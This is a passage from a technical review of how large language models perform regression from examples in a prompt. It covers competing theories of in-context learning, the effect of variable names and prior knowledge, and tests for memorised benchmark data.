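The errors were about the same with four inputs as with one, although 49 examples cover four dimensions far more thinly. Akata and colleagues call this particularly impressive, but always guessing the same number would also give similar errors in both cases.

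Other model families did worse than Qwen-3. In the Llama family, only Llama-3.1-70B beat the nearest-neighbour reference, and only occasionally, while the errors of Llama-3.2-3B were larger than the range of the targets. Gemma 3 models did better than Llama. The Mistral models did very poorly, and the one with 24 billion weights did worse than the one with 7 billion. Good results with Qwen-3 are therefore not evidence that language models in general can do in-context regression.

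### Whether the models expect rough functions

With few examples, any method has to assume something about the function's shape. Akata and colleagues tried to identify the models' assumptions in three steps.

1. Give the examples from a prompt to several Gaussian processes with different kernels.
2. For each kernel, calculate how probable the language model's prediction would be.
3. Average over many predictions and see which kernel gives the highest probability.

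For functions of one input, the Matérn ½ kernel, which assumes jagged functions, fitted the predictions best at every model size, even when the true function was smooth. Short length scales also fitted better than long ones. People tend to expect smooth functions, so the models would differ from humans in this respect. With two inputs, a smoother Matérn kernel fitted best, and with three or four inputs, the squared exponential kernel did.

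The method has a serious flaw, which Akata and colleagues point out themselves. A Gaussian process with a rough kernel spreads its probability for the next value more widely, so it penalises misses less. Suppose a smooth kernel and a rough kernel predict the same value, and the language model's answer is 0.3 away from it. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the smooth kernel and 0.3 for the rough one, the log probability densities are −15.9 and −0.2. The rough kernel scores much higher, although both kernels made the same prediction.

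To see how much this matters, they replaced the language model with Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. Predictions from a smooth Gaussian process on smooth functions also looked much more probable under the rough kernel, so the method gave the wrong answer.

A partial correction added the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions, with the amount estimated from the data. The language models' predictions were then more probable under smoother kernels in some cases, but the preference for short length scales remained. The models may have a real tendency toward functions that change quickly, but the evidence for a general preference for rough functions is weak.

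### What further training changed

Akata and colleagues then trained the models further on smooth functions with a length scale of 8, the kind that had fitted the models' predictions worst. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct digits, with reinforcement learning, which samples several answers and rewards those closer to the true value. Both methods changed only a small set of added weights.

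Both methods moved the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions towards those of the Gaussian process, but they differed in how well the training carried over to rough functions. The table gives the average log probability of the models' predictions under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. Higher values (closer to zero) indicate a better match.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
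|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion weights, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion weights, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion weights, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning improved the match in all four rows. Supervised fine-tuning improved it only for the smaller model on smooth functions, the kind used in training. Akata and colleagues interpret this as the model memorising the training data rather than learning something general.

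A few very bad answers can dominate an average of these scores, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. A closer match to the smooth kernel is also not obviously desirable when the true function is rough. Part of the improvement may come from steadier answers. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B's errors became much less erratic and its predictions became more probable under every kernel.

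### Three theories of the algorithm

Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what a transformer does with the examples in its prompt, comparing it to gradient descent, kernel regression or Bayesian inference. The flats from the beginning show how these accounts differ. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation uses only floor area and price. Let a be a flat's area minus the mean of 67 m², and p its price minus the mean of 286. The task is to find a slope w so that p is close to w × a.

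**Gradient descent** starts with w = 0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the squared error:

new w = w + η × average of a(p − wa)

Here η is the step size. With η = 0.001, the slope goes from 0 to 2.12, 3.27 and 3.90, and eventually settles at 4.64, which is the linear regression answer. For a flat of 70 m², the predictions after each step are 292, 296 and 298, and finally 300. (The true rule gives 305, but it also uses age.)

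Since w starts at 0, the slope after the first step is η times the average of a × p, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the example prices. A transformer's attention layers also compute weighted sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is why these layers can resemble steps of an optimisation algorithm.

**Kernel regression** averages the example prices without fitting a slope, giving more weight to flats closer in size. If the weights fall off over about 10 m², flats 2 and 3 account for most of the prediction, which is again 300. Requeima and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2023) for this account of language models.

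**Bayesian inference** starts with a belief about which slopes are plausible and updates it with the examples. If the belief and the noise both follow normal distributions, and slopes near zero are the most plausible at first, the average slope after the update is

w = (sum of a × p) / (sum of a² + λ)

This is the formula for ridge regression, a standard variant of linear regression. The constant λ is larger when the data are noisier or the initial belief is firmer. With λ = 500, the slope is 10,590 / 2,780 = 3.81 and the prediction is 297.

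| Method | Flat of 70 m² | Flat of 130 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, three steps | 298 | 532 |
| Gradient descent, until it settles | 300 | 579 |
| Kernel regression | 300 | 435 |
| Bayesian inference (λ = 500) | 297 | 526 |

Within the range of the examples, the methods' predictions are nearly impossible to tell apart. For a flat larger than any in the prompt, kernel regression stands out because it predicts an average of the example prices, which can't exceed the highest one. Gradient descent that stops early still gives almost the same predictions as Bayesian inference, so even very accurate measurements of a model's predictions may not reveal which of these two it resembles.

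The accuracy results suggest that Claude 3 Opus does not make its predictions with the simplest averaging methods. It beat 70 versions of nearest neighbours, half of which weighted closer examples more heavily, and it nearly matched linear regression when only one feature mattered. An average of nearby targets would have had a much larger error.

### What researchers have shown in purpose-trained transformers

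Most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from transformers that researchers trained on regression problems, or whose weights they set by hand. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the main results. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression can imitate gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such transformers approximate gradient descent and can learn more advanced versions of it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) shows mathematically that the best possible weights for a simplified transformer carry out one step of gradient descent, with the step size adapted to the data, and that additional layers can each carry out another step.

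The two groups disagree about larger networks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues saw gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved like exact linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues maintain that larger ones also use gradient descent, after transforming the data.

These studies, like the experiments of Garg and colleagues, show what a transformer can learn to do, which may differ from what a language model does. The Bayesian account also began with a small artificial dataset, which Xie and colleagues used to argue that a model infers the hidden task behind its examples.

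### Tests in models trained on text

Shen and colleagues looked for gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an open language model. They first objected that the handwritten weights look nothing like those of real models. One construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the share in LLaMA's matrices is far smaller. The handwritten weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, so they would have to change whenever a user added one.

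A second objection is that standard gradient descent is unaffected by the order of the examples, because it averages over all of them. LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed considerably when Shen and colleagues gave it the same eight examples in ten different orders in the prompt. They changed much less when the researchers trained the model on the examples instead, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time.

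Besides gradient descent, this objection applies to linear regression, kernel regression and Bayesian inference with independent examples, because they also ignore the order of the examples. Order strongly affected Mixtral's errors in the layout tests by Requeima and colleagues, so none of the three theories can be exactly right for these models. A model might still approximate one of them while being influenced by order.

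Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the model's answers when it saw examples in the prompt with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

All of these comparisons used text classification, so they bear on regression only indirectly. The theory also suggests that a transformer updates a small model somewhere inside it. Shen and colleagues tested only a few guesses about where, because checking every possible part of the network would take too much computation. Their results rule out the claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning in general, but a transformer could still be running a hidden regression procedure.

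Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a more numerical test of the Bayesian theory in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used a property that any Bayesian method must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If the method generates more data from its own predictions and adds them to the real data, its prediction must stay the same on average, because the generated data contain no new information.

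A coin shows how this works. Suppose 10 flips gave 3 heads, and all biases of the coin seemed equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/3. Now invent one flip. With probability 1/3 it is heads, and the estimate rises to 5/13. With probability 2/3 it is tails, and the estimate falls to 4/13. The average is

1/3 × 5/13 + 2/3 × 4/13 = 13/39 = 1/3

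Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated the next 25, although GPT-4 often failed. More models failed when they generated the next 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words.

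Failures over long sequences are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would do so at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. For this reason, Falck and colleagues focused on shorter sequences and removed outliers. The failures with normally distributed numbers occurred over only 50 steps, so they are stronger evidence.

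Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as real data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues suggest that assistant training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips.

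Most of these tests had the model predict the next value in a sequence, without any features, so they don't measure how Bayesian a model's regression predictions are. They also don't show that the predictions are inaccurate, because a method can break the rules of probability slightly and still have a small error.

Vacareanu and colleagues tested RWKV, a language model with 14 billion weights that isn't a transformer. It ranked below the transformers but beat the simple rules on all but two datasets. The usual kind of attention may help with regression, but it doesn't seem to be essential, which complicates theories based on attention.

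A more decisive test would trace the calculation inside a pretrained model as it processes a regression prompt. Researchers could look for an internal quantity that behaves like the slope w, change it, and see whether the prediction changes by the expected amount. The probes of Piskorz and colleagues recover the coming prediction from the model's internal activity, but not the steps that produce it.

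### Why asking the model does not settle it

A language model's description of how it reached a number may have little to do with the actual calculation. Vacareanu and colleagues collected several explanations from Claude 3 Opus. For the second Friedman formula, its explanation described fitting a linear regression and listed the coefficients. Its answer of 436.6 was very close to the true value of 434.5, but the equation it wrote gives a result more than eight times as large.

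On the wavy line, the explanation made the answer worse. Claude 3 Opus predicted 40.69 when its explanation described fitting a straight line, and 30.91 when prompted for the number alone. The true value was 30.86. In a third case, its explanation described averaging the two nearest neighbours, examples 50 and 54, although the prompt contained only 50 examples.

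## What variable names and background knowledge add

In most of the formula tests, the models saw only numbers and had to infer the relationship from the examples. Real tables usually have column names, which let a language model draw on what it learned in training, for instance that larger flats cost more.

Ma and colleagues use the term semantic grounding for the match between a variable's name and the values it describes. The values 50, 80, 65, 100 and 40 match the heading "floor area (m²)". They don't match "age (years)", which belongs in a table of flats but describes another column, or "wind speed", which has nothing to do with flats.

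Column names can trigger either general knowledge of a subject or memory of a specific dataset. The knowledge that larger flats cost more helps predict the price of an unlisted flat, while a memorised price of 280 for flat 3 helps only with flat 3. Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that approximate knowledge is hard to tell apart from contamination. In Ma and colleagues' study, six of the 20 datasets came out after all five models were trained, which makes memory a less likely explanation for the results below.

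### Accuracy with and without names

Ma and colleagues used datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, dental measurements and bike-share trips, each with 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 features. They gave each of the five language models 0 to 100 examples and ran every test with five random selections of rows. In the version without names, the prompt left out the feature names and called the target "target value".

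The seven baselines were TabPFN, tuned XGBoost, a tuned random forest, ridge regression, ordinary linear regression, a Gaussian process and CARTE, a neural network for tables that also takes column names as input. The table shows the median R² of the language models as a group and of the three best baselines.

| Examples | Language models, names | Language models, no names | TabPFN | XGBoost | Random forest |
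|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | 0.015 | −0.008 | −0.066 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.657 | 0.677 | 0.528 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.828 |

Given variable names but no examples, the models predicted less accurately than always guessing the mean would have. Even after the best possible linear rescaling, their predictions would have explained only about 11% of the variation, so scale was not the only problem.

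With five examples, the individual language models reached a median R² between 0.177 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.429 (GPT-5.2), while the three best baselines were between −0.066 and 0.015. With 100 examples, the language models as a group were nearly tied with the three baselines (0.865 and 0.846), but individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash (0.917) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.907) matched TabPFN, while Qwen3.5-397B (0.805) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.767) did worse than all three baselines.

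Variable names account for essentially all of the language models' advantage when there are few examples. Without names, the language models were about as accurate as TabPFN with five and ten examples, and less accurate with 25 or more. Adding names improved the language models about as much as doubling the number of examples. In the table, for instance, 25 examples with names gave 0.745, and 50 without names gave 0.762.

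A method also needs background knowledge about variable names to benefit from them. CARTE uses the names too, but they raised its R² by no more than 0.025, however many examples it was given. It represents names with word vectors, which contain far less information about engineering or chemistry than a large language model does.

Nafar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Their three datasets covered graduate admission chances for Indian students, medical insurance costs in the United States, and prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. Prompts with variable names led to much better predictions than anonymous ones at 10 examples, but the gap closed at 100. With names, the models also generally beat ridge regression and a random forest at 10 and 30 examples, though the random forest was a weak baseline because its trees were limited to a depth of two.

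To measure the benefit for each prediction, they defined a Knowledge Effect Ratio:

KER = 100 × (error without names − error with names) / (error without names)

Suppose the new flat costs 305, and a model predicts 320 without names and 311 with them. Names reduce the error from 15 to 6, so the ratio is 9/15, or 60%. On the admissions data, the median ratio stayed near zero. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little about Indian admissions. But the dataset's three features also rise and fall together so closely that one of them provides nearly all the predictive information, so names may have had little to add.

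### Why the names have to match

Variable names might improve predictions for reasons other than background knowledge, such as making the prompt look more like ordinary text. Ma and colleagues tested this by changing the names or the values in several ways, always with five examples.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0.343 |
| All correct, but with rescaled values | 0.234 |
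| Feature names only | 0.334 |
| Target name only | 0.063 |
| Feature names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Shuffling the names among the columns removed almost all of the benefit, even though the names still came from the right subject area. The small gain that remained probably came from the target name, which stayed correct. Names from an unrelated field did no better than no names. Nafar and colleagues found the same when they replaced names with those of unrelated variables that had the same range of values, such as "married" for "smoker status". The benefit therefore comes from pairing each column with its correct name.

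Comparing correct names with wrong ones can be misleading, because wrong names can make predictions worse and create a large gap even when correct names don't help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) makes this point about TabLLM, an earlier method that uses language models to classify rows of tables. The paper recommends comparing both with an anonymous version that keeps the layout but replaces each name with a fixed code such as "feature_001".

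Ma and colleagues' compact layout comes close to this. Its gain of 0.305 from feature names is the difference between two medians, however. The median gain on individual datasets was only 0.089, and several datasets gained almost nothing. In the original layout, the corresponding estimate was 0.237. Feature names help, but how much depends on the dataset, the layout and the way of averaging.

How much variable names help depends partly on the subject matter. Names added little on two drug-solubility datasets and one on the energy of molecules, where the features are technical molecular descriptors whose names convey little meaning compared with a name like "floor area".

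Requeima and colleagues found a similar effect when Mixtral-8x7B Instruct predicted American house prices from ten example houses. Adding features such as local income, living space and the number of bedrooms reduced the error when the prompt labelled them, but not when it gave only the numbers. The labelled prompts also named the city, while the unlabelled ones gave only coordinates, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

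### Predictions steered by a description

A prompt can include much more background than column names. Requeima and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the same two invented data points each time and asked it to continue the series for 50 steps, changing only the text before the points.

When the text described daily temperatures in Montreal in January, about half of the predicted values were below zero. For May, the predictions moved above zero. When the text described monthly rainfall in Singapore or San Diego, the predictions followed that city's seasonal pattern. When the series was a share price, all predictions were positive, and they fell if the text mentioned that the company would eventually go out of business. The model could also use a statement that the price would reach zero on day 30, which required it to connect "day" with the input and "price" with the output.

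Most of these statements would be hard to build into a Gaussian process because someone would have to translate each one into a formula, whereas a language model can be given the sentence itself. The rainfall test also shows how easily the two kinds of recall can be confused, since Singapore's wet months are both general knowledge and recorded in a well-known dataset.

The evidence is mostly visual, however. Requeima and colleagues plotted the predictions for each scenario but had no true values to compare them with, because the two starting points were invented. For San Diego, where the description conflicted with those two points, the median prediction stayed too close to the points and didn't match the city's actual rainfall.

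### Whether longer reasoning helps

If variable names help by bringing up relevant knowledge, reasoning about them before answering might help further. Ma and colleagues repeated the five-example test with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They set a reasoning budget of 2,000 tokens, except for GPT-5.2, which they set to low effort.

Reasoning hardly changed accuracy. When the prompt included variable names, reasoning raised R² in 49 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset, about what chance would give, and the median change was −0.005. Without names, it raised R² in 46. The typical reply grew from fewer than ten tokens to 1,374, and the cost rose about sevenfold. A larger reasoning budget might improve accuracy more.

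The models' written reasoning did reflect the names. For engineering datasets, the models used words such as "stiffness" and "failure" that were absent from the prompt, and for dental datasets they mentioned incisors and molars. Without names, they mostly used words like "feature" and "numerical". As Ma and colleagues added more feature names, the number of specialist terms per reply rose from 1 to 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from fewer than 1 to 17 for Qwen3.5-397B. Over the same steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained a median of 0.25 in R², and Qwen3.5-397B gained 0.17.

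This doesn't show that the written thoughts produced the better predictions, because the models were just as accurate when they answered with only a number. They can evidently use a variable name without writing about it.

### A test in which only the names can decide

In real data, variable names and examples usually suggest the same relationship, so a good prediction could come from either. Nafar and colleagues describe in-context regression as a spectrum from retrieving stored knowledge to learning from the examples. A model shifts towards learning when the prompt includes more examples, and towards retrieval when it includes more named features.

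To check that the models learn from the examples at all, the researchers kept the variable names and replaced the example targets with random numbers. Predictions were worse than with any other prompt, and worse with 100 random targets than with 10. This contradicts the claim by Min and colleagues (2022), based on classification, that the correctness of example answers hardly matters. But random targets can't show how a model weighs its background knowledge against the data, because they contain no pattern to learn.

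Ma and colleagues designed a cleaner test, using 25 textbook formulas with two inputs that play different roles. One describes a beam that rests on supports at both ends and sags under a load in the middle. With the span, load and material fixed, the deflection (how far the middle sags) is

deflection = C / (width × depth³)

Depth matters much more than width, which is why a plank bends less on its edge than lying flat. But in every example, the width equals the depth. With C = 1.6 × 10⁸ and all lengths in millimetres, the examples could look like this.

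| Width | Depth | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.600 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.655 |
| 140 | 140 | 0.416 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.244 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.100 |

If width and depth both equal u, the correct formula and the wrong one, C / (width³ × depth), both become C/u⁴. Both fit the examples perfectly, so no statistical method could choose between them from the numbers. Their predictions differ only for new beams with unequal sides.

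| New beam | Correct formula | Roles exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wide, 200 deep | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 200 wide, 100 deep | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each model received three versions of the prompt: one with the correct names, one with the two names swapped, and one with neutral labels such as "first geometric dimension". All three described the physical situation but gave no formula.

Ma and colleagues summarise the predictions with a relation score:

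T = log( ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u) ) / log( f(u, v) / f(v, u) )

Here f is the correct formula, ŷ is the model's prediction, and (u, v) and (v, u) are the same two numbers in opposite order. For the beams above, the correct ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. A model that predicts 0.2 and 0.8 scores 1, and one that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 scores −1. Predicting 0.4 for both scores 0, and predicting 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.5. The score depends only on the ratio of the two predictions, so doubling both wouldn't change it.

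The median score was between 0.61 and 0.98 with the correct names, depending on the type of formula. It was 0 with neutral labels, as expected if the numbers contain no clue. Swapping the names made the median score negative in all 25 tasks.

The models applied the formulas with very different precision. A typical prediction by Gemini 3 Flash was 0.7% away from the value that the variable names implied, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini's accuracy suggests that it used something close to the actual formula, not just a general idea that depth matters more. However, these are standard formulas, and few real tables follow one so exactly.

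### When the examples contradict the names

Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the examples with rows that had unequal inputs and followed the wrong formula, so that a beam 100 wide and 200 deep would sag by 0.8 instead of 0.2. This should change a model's predictions only if the model relies on the data rather than the variable names.

With five contradicting examples out of five, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 under neutral labels. With the correct names, it fell from 0.89 to only −0.24. To express the influence of the names as one number, Ma and colleagues define the prior weight:

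prior weight = (T with names − T without names) / (1 − T without names)

The weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the contradicting examples have no effect. For the scores above, it is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about one third. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also depended on the formula. For soil strength, the median prediction followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

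A high prior weight is useful when the data don't contain enough information to determine the answer. In an experiment with 20 uninformative examples, Gemini 3 Flash had a weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) of 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a high prior weight is harmful when prior knowledge doesn't apply, so a scientist with a few surprising measurements might get better predictions from a model that gives more weight to the measurements.

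### The Bayesian observer

To test whether the shift follows the rules of probability, Ma and colleagues compared it with a simple calculation that they call a Bayesian observer. The observer considers just two possibilities, the formula that the names imply and the one with the roles exchanged. It starts with some odds in favour of the names, and each contradicting example divides those odds by a fixed number r:

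odds after k contradicting examples = starting odds / rᵏ

If P is the resulting probability that the names are right, and the model blends the two formulas on a logarithmic scale, the observer predicts a relation score of 2P − 1. For example, P = 0.75 gives a prediction of 0.2^0.75 × 0.8^0.25 = 0.28 for the first new beam. Without names, the starting odds are even.

Typical values for Gemini 3 Flash were a starting probability of 0.92 (odds of 11.5 to 1) and r = 1.52, which give the following curve.

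| Contradicting examples | P with names | Score with names | Score without names | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | −0.78 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.42 | −0.93 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The variable names matter a great deal when few examples contradict them, but hardly at all when all 20 do. Ma and colleagues fitted the observer to prompts with up to five contradicting examples out of 20, then used it to predict the results for 8, 12, 16 and 20. The predicted and actual prior weights had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.997 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2.

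Those correlations are limited evidence because they rest on only four points, and any two steadily falling curves would correlate strongly. The average error is better evidence. With variable names, the actual scores of the same four models differed from the predicted ones by 0.10 or less on average. For individual formulas the errors were much larger, typically between 0.26 and 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer therefore describes the average trend well but is unreliable for any particular task.

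The observer doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3.2 even on average. The model's scores with names were 0.40 lower than predicted, because it moved towards the contradicting examples faster than the observer predicted. It also responded about twice as strongly to each contradicting example with names as without them. Names can change only the starting odds in the observer, so it can't reproduce this difference. Perhaps the names helped DeepSeek-V3.2 interpret the examples instead of giving it a prior belief that made it resist them.

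A goodness-of-fit test didn't reject the observer for any of the five models. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 also passed, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a moderate misfit. These results concern the models' answers, and a different calculation inside the network could produce the same curve.

### Whether examples crowd out knowledge

A prior should lose influence when the data contradict it, but *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given examples in the prompt rely less on known formulas even when the examples agree with those formulas.

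The study has 60 tasks, 12 from each of five fields. Each task gives the model measurements, and the model must use them to work out hidden quantities before it can calculate the answer. In one task, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object and must predict when the object will reach 30 °C, which requires working out its cooling rate and the temperature of its surroundings. GPT-5.2 answered 50 versions of every task without examples and 50 with ten examples, writing out its reasoning each time. The examples came from the same formula as the question but showed only the measurements and the answer. GPT-4o then classified each solution as using a known formula, a pattern fitted to the examples, or a mixture.

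| Field | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Change (points) | Known formula, no examples | Known formula, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 | 85.7% | 65.7% |

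The use of known formulas fell in every field, including those where accuracy did not fall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 became less accurate in economics and more accurate in geoscience, but a few tasks contributed much of the change. Without the two most extreme tasks in each field, the loss in economics shrinks to 9.2 points and the gain in geoscience to 4.6.

In an economics task about two competing firms, GPT-5.2 calculated the benefit to consumers from a formula when given no examples, and got the correct answer of 1,481.5. When given examples, it derived the right quantity of goods but then interpolated between two example answers and got 1,544.8. In a geoscience task about particles sinking through water, it applied the right law without examples but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added. With examples that showed the direction of the change,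 its accuracy on that task rose from 26% to 100%.

Jang and colleagues call this knowledge displacement. In their account, knowledge and pattern-fitting compete, and the mere presence of numerical examples favours pattern-fitting. The effect on accuracy then depends on which method works better. Ma and colleagues interpret the same finding as ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the prior contributes less as examples accumulate.

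Ma and colleagues' interpretation fits geoscience well. If a model is unsure whether to add or subtract, examples should show it which is correct. Jang and colleagues' own figures support this, because accuracy among the solutions that still used a known formula rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. By a rough calculation, that accounts for more than 11 points of the 13.3-point improvement, so most of the improvement came from applying formulas correctly rather than abandoning them.

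The economics results are harder to explain as updating. Examples generated by a formula should make that formula more probable. With enough data, a model may no longer need its prior, but a correct prior shouldn't make its answers worse. Yet accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 76.4% after a single example. That was most of the total drop, and one example is far too little data to justify trusting a fitted pattern. Giving the model the name of the right equation alongside ten examples didn't help either (67.9%). Asking it to state the formula before it saw the examples brought accuracy only to 75.4%.

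Displacement doesn't explain the whole drop. Among economics solutions that still used a known formula, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%, and this decline accounts for about half of the loss. The scoring may also exaggerate the practical damage. The interpolated answer of 1,544.8 counts as wrong, but it is only 4% too high, which would be a good result in most regression problems.

One of Jang and colleagues' experiments measures displacement without classifying written reasoning. For each question, they calculated the correct answer and the answer that a linear regression on the ten examples would give, then measured how the examples changed the probability that three small open models assigned to each. The regression's answer typically became about 4 to 17 times as probable, while the correct answer's probability fell to between 18% and 41% of its earlier value. A model that has learned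 the formula should not shift this way if it updates properly on accurate examples. But these models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so they may not have learned the formulas well enough for the examples to displace much.

A decisive test would use examples that agree with the known formula but don't help distinguish it from the alternative. Ma and colleagues' beams with equal sides are equally likely under both formulas, so a Bayesian model should give the same relation score after 20 of them as after 5. If examples displace knowledge just by being in the prompt, the score should drift towards 0.

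Ma and colleagues ran both sizes, and their results show a slight hint of such a drift. With five equal-sided examples, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a median score of 1.00, while the starting probabilities fitted to the 20-example experiment correspond to about 0.84 and 0.80 respectively. This is weak evidence because the fitted curve also had to match the results with contradicting examples and can never reach exactly 1. Running the same tasks with 1, 5, 20 and 100 equal-sided examples and comparing the measured scores directly would show whether the drift is real.

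## Telling prediction from memorised data

Many of the datasets researchers use to test regression have been on the web for years, including their target values. If a language model was trained on one of them, its low error may partly reflect memory, and it may do much worse on a new table. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contamination, the presence of a test dataset in a model's training text, from memorisation, the ability to reproduce the data exactly. Contamination can improve a model's predictions even if the model can't reproduce the table.

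### What a model can recall

The simplest case is a test row that also appears in the model's training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examined a test in which a model had to predict Bitcoin's closing price. The model's training data contained the record for 27 May 2019 in three places, each with the closing price.

A model can also recall a dataset's typical values. Bike-share services in Chicago and Jersey City publish their trip records every month. A model trained on older records may have memorised roughly how many trips a station gets in a day, and so estimate a new month well without learning anything from the examples in the prompt.

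When the data is artificial, a model may have memorised the formula that generated it. The random rows that Vacareanu and colleagues generated were almost certainly new to the models, but a model that matched the rows to one of Friedman's formulas could use it to calculate the target.

### Formulas that no model has seen

Writing a new formula removes most of this risk. One of the five that Vacareanu and colleagues wrote is an altered version of Friedman's second formula:

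y = ( x₁⁴ + (x₂x₃ − 2/(√x₂ √x₄))² )^(3/4)

Claude 3 Opus also ranked high on the new formulas, and it can't have recalled them or their rows. It may have been familiar with similar shapes, such as lines and waves, but that is useful knowledge rather than contamination. The main limitation is that success on a formula doesn't show whether a model has memorised a real table.

Vacareanu and colleagues also tested whether naming the Friedman datasets in the prompt helped, as it might if the models had stored information associated with those names. On the second formula, adding the name changed the MAE from 32.8 to 39.1 for GPT-4, from 6.4 to 5.4 for Claude 3 Opus, and from 5.4 to 11.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet. A single answer caused most of Sonnet's increase. None of the differences on the three formulas was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

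This is a weak check, because a model might recognise the data without the name, for example from the unusual range of the second input (about 126 to 1,759). The size of the errors is more informative. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, even someone who knew the formula would be off by about 2 on average. GPT-4's error was more than ten times that, so it wasn't calculating the formula accurately. Claude 3 Opus came closer, but linear regression with polynomial features, which has no memory of other datasets, did better still.

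### Asking the model to continue the table

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) introduced several tests of whether a model has memorised a real dataset, including a three-step header test.

1. Give the model the first lines of the file, ending partway through a row.
2. Ask it to continue.
3. Compare its continuation with the real file.

In one example, the prompt demonstrated the task with house prices from California, then gave the start of a well-known census table and stopped in the middle of the word "cleaners". The model finished the word and continued with the next rows, including the six-digit sampling weights 234721 and 338409. It could not have worked out these weights from the rows above.

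In the other tests, the model must produce the next row, the first token of the next row, or one missing feature. Gorla and Puduppully report that Bordt and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised two popular datasets in full, one of iris flowers and one of wines. When Bordt and colleagues altered datasets to make memorised values less useful, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

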